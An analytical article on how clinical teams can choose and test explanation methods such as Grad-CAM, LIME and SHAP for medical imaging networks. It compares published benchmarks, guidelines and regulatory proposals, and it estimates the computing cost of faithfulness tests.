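*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) pooled 67 medical imaging studies and reported a fidelity of 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP. If these figures were sound, they would be a strong argument for using LIME instead of Grad-CAM and SHAP, the two most popular methods.

But Singh and colleagues put LIME's fidelity at 0.81 in their abstract, then write in a later section that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40%. They don't give the individual studies' results in the text, so a reader can't work out which figure is right. They also acknowledge that the studies differed greatly and measured fidelity in different ways, so neither figure is a sound basis for choosing a method.

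### Whether the most used method wins

Grad-CAM's position varies a lot between the comparisons. "Best method" in the table excludes methods that a team had developed itself.

| Comparison | What it measured | Best method | Grad-CAM's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 chest X-ray benchmark | Localisation | Grad-CAM | Generally first of 7 |
| Jones Ortega and colleagues | Localisation | Depends on network and metric | Within 0.01 of the best overlap |
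| Xiong and colleagues | Overlap with verified regions | Depends on dataset | Third or fourth of 11 |
| Arends and colleagues | Faithfulness on ECGs | SmoothGrad | Last of 12 |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | Faithfulness on breast MRI | Depends on scoring | First on overall deletion |
| Kowsar and colleagues | Mostly faithfulness | Depends on network | First to fourth of 11 in the summary |
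| Repetto and colleagues | Robustness | Depends on noise and metric | Usually behind Grad-CAM++ or SmoothGrad |

It succeeds most clearly at localisation on chest X-rays and fails most clearly on ECGs. Clinical researchers most often use it to explain a convolutional network's prediction from a medical image, but the evidence for this use is surprisingly limited. The 2022 benchmark covers this use but doesn't measure faithfulness. Kowsar and colleagues do measure it, but their results conflict and come from small, low-resolution images.

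The other popular methods have received even less attention. Only the ECG comparison includes any version of SHAP, and none of the seven comparisons includes LIME. Many clinical studies use SHAP to explain models based on tables of patient data, but none of these teams tested such models, so their results neither support nor undermine SHAP's popularity for that purpose.

Some differences between methods are large enough to matter. On ECGs, replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad would give a team explanations that identify far more of the input the network relies on, although the team should check how much those explanations depend on the network's weights. On bone X-rays, replacing Grad-CAM with one of its variants would barely change the overlap. For the vision-language models, a better cut-off doubled the overlap score for integrated gradients, so a method's reported score can depend heavily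 on how carefully someone set it up.

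## Choosing a method by benchmark

Published comparisons of explanation methods disagree too much for a clinical team to rely on them, so a team that wants to choose by faithfulness has to test at least a few methods on its own model. Several research groups have proposed ways to do this, but they differ on which test to run first and whether to combine the results into a single score.

### Criteria that every method can fail

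Jin and colleagues wrote their Clinical XAI Guidelines (XAI is short for explainable AI) for developers who have a trained model and don't know which explanation method to use. They set five criteria:

1. Understandability: clinicians can read the explanation without technical training.
2. Clinical relevance: the explanation fits the way clinicians reason about a case.
3. Truthfulness: the explanation reflects how the model reached its output, which is faithfulness under another name.
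4. Informative plausibility: the explanation looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong.
5. Computational efficiency: the explanation arrives before the clinician needs it.

Understandability and clinical relevance apply to a whole type of explanation, such as heatmaps, so developers can check them early by showing sketches to clinicians. The other criteria apply to individual methods. Plausibility alone is not one of the criteria. Truthfulness has to come before informative plausibility, because a doctor who judges a model by its explanation assumes the explanation is true.

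Jin and colleagues then applied the criteria to 16 heatmap methods, using networks for brain and knee MRI. Neurosurgeons could read the heatmaps but found them only partly relevant to their work, because a heatmap shows where the model found something but doesn't describe what it found. One surgeon said, "I didn't understand why my eyes were being driven to those spots".

To test truthfulness, the team ran a deletion test and compared each heatmap with a shuffled copy of itself. They also blanked out every combination of the four image types in a brain MRI examination, calculated a Shapley value for each type from the network's accuracy, and checked whether the heatmaps ranked the types in the same order. The last test used artificial tumours whose shape matched the diagnosis every time on one type of image and 70% of the time on another. When the two types conflicted, the network followed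 the reliable one in at least 99% of cases, so the team knew which image a faithful heatmap should highlight.

In the deletion columns below, 0 means no better than the shuffled copy. In every column, higher is better.

| Method | Deletion, brain | Deletion, knee | Image types, brain | Artificial tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
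| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.31 | 0.00 | Not applicable | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | Not tested | Not applicable | 0.02 |

On the knee network, none of the 12 methods tested did better than its shuffled copy. A team that followed the guidelines would have to publish that model without a heatmap or build a different one. Searching the literature for the most popular method could never lead a team to that decision.

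The brain results are harder to judge because the guidelines don't set a passing score. Jin and colleagues concluded that all 16 methods were unsuitable for clinical use, since none was truthful on both tasks. But they didn't test four of them, including Grad-CAM, on the knee task, and several methods clearly beat the shuffled copies on the brain task.

Guided backpropagation scored best overall on the brain task in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, but its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. It may have scored well because it highlights edges and the network happened to rely on the edges of tumours. The benchmark didn't include a randomisation test. Adding one would take little effort and would probably have ruled out guided backpropagation.

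They also found no significant correlation between the methods' rankings on the brain and the knee, and suggest that results may not carry over from one task to another. The deletion scores are weak evidence for this because the knee scores all lie between −0.05 and 0.00, and their order is probably mostly noise. The artificial tumours are a greater concern because the ranking they produced had almost no correlation with either ranking on real brain scans (0.08 and −0.05), although the artificial task also used a different network.

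### Letting software weigh the criteria

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, automated part of the choice. Users of their software, AutoXAI, pick a question, such as "Why this prediction?", and a type of answer, such as a list of feature scores. The software selects the methods that fit, tries many settings for each, and ranks the results by a weighted average:

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}w_q\,s_q$$

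Here $n$ is the number of qualities the user cares about, $s_q$ is the rescaled score for quality $q$, and $w_q$ is the weight the user gives it.

In the main example, a data scientist and a physician want to explain a network that predicts how diabetes will progress, using ten features from each of 442 patients. They give faithfulness a weight of 2, robustness 1 and brevity 0.5. LIME beats Kernel SHAP at every explanation length shown. The last column of the table gives LIME's totals recalculated with a brevity weight of zero.

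| Features in LIME's explanation | Robustness | Faithfulness | Brevity | Total | Total without brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.939 |

The top recommended explanation names a single feature, and it ranks first only because it is short. The order reverses if the physician doesn't mind reading five features. Cugny and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the physician look at explanations of several lengths before choosing.

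LIME's lead over Kernel SHAP may come partly from the faithfulness metric, infidelity, which here changes the features by adding random noise. Suppose a model multiplies a feature by 3, and a patient is 2 units above the average. The correct SHAP value is 6, because the feature adds 6 to the prediction. If noise raises the feature by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3. The metric multiplies the explanation's score by the size of the change, so the SHAP value gives 0.6 instead of 0.3, which counts as an error. A method that reported the slope, 3, would get a perfect result. The SHAP value is also correct, but it measures how much the feature contributes to this patient's prediction, while the slope measures how much the prediction changes when the feature does.

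Cugny and colleagues instead suggest that the network made little use of relationships between features, or used them differently from how Kernel SHAP detects them. Either cause is possible. On a second diabetes dataset, the two methods had much closer scores, 1.412 and 1.282. AutoXAI tunes each method to do well on the chosen metrics, so a flaw in a metric affects the settings as well as the ranking. Users should therefore check the top-ranked method on patients they didn't use for tuning, preferably with another metric too.

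### What a large public benchmark can settle

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 2D images (including retinal scans), 3D medical volumes, and point clouds (3D shapes stored as lists of points), with three datasets and three networks for each. The team published all of the roughly 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 metric scores so that other researchers can check the rankings or add a method.

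Metrics come in different units, so averaging their raw scores can let one metric dominate. Klein and colleagues rank the methods on each metric, then report the average rank and how much the ranks vary. The table shows average ranks for six methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

| Method | Faithfulness, images | Faithfulness, volumes | Robustness, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
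| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.0 | 12.8 | 6.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 14.5 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 14.5 |

If a paper reports only that it used "SHAP", the variant could be the best of the 17 methods for images or the second worst. Grad-CAM is average on images and second to last on volumes, where Klein and colleagues found its maps coarse and blocky. They advise against using it on volumes, which include CT and MRI scans.

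The metrics behind Grad-CAM's average also disagreed a lot. On images, it ranked third on one metric and twelfth on the deletion test, so a researcher who reported a single metric could make it look excellent or mediocre. For each combination of image dataset and network, the team tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The metrics passed this test in all combinations for expected gradients, 56% for Grad-CAM and a third for integrated gradients.

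A clinical team could use LATEC's rankings without running its own tests if they carried over to new models. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually do carry over between networks and datasets of the same kind, but the Grad-CAM family is one of the main exceptions, probably because the last convolutional layer represents different things in different networks. Grad-CAM, the most popular method in medical imaging, is therefore one of the least safe to choose based on someone else's results. Elangovan and Ting also cite a comparison of eight methods by Duan and colleagues, in which the ranking changed markedly between networks and datasets.

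A benchmark can also create a new default method. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice in many situations, describing it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their table supports this for images and volumes but not for point clouds, where the method's average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. Clinical researchers could cite the recommendation without testing anything, much as Ihongbe and colleagues cited a study of satellite images. This would be better than citing popularity, because the recommendation rests on measurements, but the researchers still wouldn't know how faithful their own heatmaps were.

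LATEC compares the methods only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is faithful enough to use. If all 17 performed as badly as the methods on the knee network, one would still rank first. LATEC is most useful for helping a team decide which methods to test.

### A selection procedure

A team can combine these proposals. Suppose a hospital has trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and suspects that the network relies on a marker that one scanner prints in the corner of its images.

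The team should begin by writing down what the explanation is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote a checklist for judging research papers about explanation that can also help here. Its five points are a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that matches the objective, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users in a real setting. They give "helps trust" as an example of too vague a claim. The hospital could claim that hiding the highest-scored regions lowers the pneumonia score more than hiding other regions of the same size. This claim determines which test to run, and the result could refute it.

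The team then shortlists methods that are compatible with the network. The shortlist should include Grad-CAM, since readers will expect it, and some methods that work differently, such as expected gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME. The team should tune each method with similar effort, or the comparison may only show which method was tuned most carefully.

At this stage, the team can also ask whether the hospital needs a post-hoc method. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models wherever feasible, and MedicalPatchNet came within 0.001 of an ordinary network's score on chest X-rays. If such a model is accurate enough, the team could use it and skip most of this procedure, though it would still have to test the explanations. This isn't an option if the hospital bought the network and can't change it.

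Researchers then need baselines to compare the methods against. For Grad-CAM, random blobs and heatmaps from other patients are fairer baselines than Jin and colleagues' shuffled maps, which scatter the scores across the image.

Before relying on a faithfulness metric, the team should test it on a case where the right answer is known. It could train a copy of the network on X-rays in which every pneumonia case has the marker and no healthy case does. If adding the marker to a healthy X-ray changes the diagnosis to pneumonia, and removing it from a pneumonia X-ray changes the diagnosis to healthy, the copy depends on the marker. The team can then draw two maps by hand, one covering the marker and one covering the lungs. A metric that scores the lung map higher is unsuitable for this purpose. The team can also use the same images to find explanation methods that miss the marker, and a weight-randomisation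 test to rule out methods whose maps don't depend on the network's weights.

Researchers can use these checks to rule out a metric or a method, but shouldn't use them to choose the best method. Chaszczewicz (2023) warns in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that results on data with a known answer may not hold for real data, and that sanity checks depend on the combination of method, model and task. The results on artificial brain tumours support this warning. The final comparison therefore has to use the hospital's actual network and ordinary X-rays that weren't used in tuning.

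### When the averages tie

Suppose three methods beat the baselines, and the team ranks them on three properties.

| Method | Faithfulness | Localisation | Robustness | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The three methods have equal averages, and counting wins doesn't separate them either, because A beats B on two of the three properties, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Researchers can't calculate which method is best without deciding which property matters most.

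The hospital wants to know whether its network relies on the marker, so it should choose A. If it wanted to direct radiologists to the diseased area, B would be better. If C is faithful enough despite coming last, it might suit a comparison of repeat scans from one patient, where a change in the map caused by slight noise could be mistaken for a change in the disease. A team that uses weights should fix them before it sees the results, so that it can't choose weights that favour the method it prefers.

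Ranks also don't show how close the methods were. Suppose method A does better than method B on the deletion test for 262 of 500 X-rays. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the team should treat them as tied on faithfulness. A split of 290 to 210 would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good.

The result can also vary from one trained network to another. Jin and colleagues trained their brain network five times, with different random starting weights each time. Grad-CAM's average advantage over its shuffled copy was 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A team that tested only one of these networks could have found a large advantage or almost none.

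The team should publish every metric it planned to use, the spread of the results, and the methods that scored lower, because selective reporting is easy otherwise. Elangovan and Ting note that someone could report InceptionV3's stability score with Layer-CAM and leave out the lower one with Grad-CAM++. They want journals and conferences to require at least two explanation methods with different mathematical foundations whenever a paper makes claims about stability or faithfulness. That would help, but researchers could still try four methods and report only the two that agree. Writing and dating a short plan before the tests would make this harder.

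### What the tests cost

A deletion test with 20 steps needs 21 forward passes per image, including one for the intact image. For five methods and 500 images, the total is

$$5\times500\times21=52{,}500$$

At 10 milliseconds per pass, this takes just under nine minutes, or about 26 minutes when repeated with three fills. Each baseline adds a fifth to the total.

Making the heatmaps can take much longer than testing them. LIME, with 1,000 altered copies of each image, would take about 83 minutes for 500 X-rays. Large 3D scans take longer. On Jin and colleagues' brain scans, one heatmap took 0.7 seconds with Grad-CAM, 67 seconds with integrated gradients, about seven and a half minutes with LIME and 37 minutes with Shapley value sampling. At those speeds, 500 scans would take LIME 62 hours and Shapley value sampling nearly 13 days. A team could test the slow methods on fewer scans, or exclude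 methods that would be too slow for the clinic.

Some tests can also be made faster. Cugny and colleagues cut the time to compute a robustness metric from 488 seconds to 1.2 by reusing earlier calculations and stopping once the result had settled. The average score changed from −70.7 to −67.6, which would be acceptable for eliminating weak methods but perhaps not for choosing between two with similar scores.

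Remove-and-retrain takes far more computation. Testing five methods at four removal levels with three random seeds requires 60 trainings, and a random baseline adds 12. If each training takes two hours, all 72 occupy one machine for six days. The test also evaluates newly trained networks instead of the hospital's own, so most clinical teams can reasonably leave it out.

For an ordinary X-ray network, the main resource a benchmark requires is probably staff time, especially to build the data with a known answer and to learn how each metric can fail.

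### Regulators and journals

Clinical teams might do this work more often if a regulator or journal insisted on it. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess explanations in medical devices. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices, but the paper is not official guidance. Under the proposal, developers would measure consistency (robustness), plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order, and report the results on a standard scorecard. The card would also name the software and list known cases where the method fails.

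They tried the first three measures on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that removes parts of the network to see what changes, did better than Eigen-CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The fidelity result fits *SVD-Fusion CAM*, which found that Eigen-CAM's maps stayed the same after the network had lost its ability to classify.

Lago and colleagues want a method to pass a plausibility test before anyone measures its fidelity, and this order is a weakness. If the hospital's network relies on the scanner's marker, a faithful method will highlight the marker, fail the plausibility test and be rejected. The team would lose the method that had revealed the fault. Lago and colleagues describe a similar case themselves, in which a faithful explanation highlights patient information in the background of an image, and they recommend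 evaluating the two properties independently. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by testing truthfulness first.

Lago and colleagues leave developers to define and justify pass thresholds for each use. This is sensible given how much the metrics disagree, but it means a completed scorecard shows only that someone ran the tests. Readers would still have to judge whether the results were good enough.

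Elangovan and Ting would also require manufacturers to name the explanation method when they apply for approval and to revalidate the explanations if they change the method. Otherwise, a hospital could receive Layer-CAM maps from a device that the regulator had assessed with Grad-CAM. Elangovan and Ting write that recent FDA guidance requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk but gives no way to resolve disagreements between methods. The document they cite covers plans for changing a device's software after it reaches the market, so it is weak evidence of a general requirement for explainability.

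None of these papers identifies a rule from the FDA, the European Union's AI Act or a medical journal that requires a faithfulness test, though such a rule may exist. But regulation doesn't seem to be a common reason for explaining a model. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, only three of the 34 people who used post-hoc methods gave compliance as a goal.
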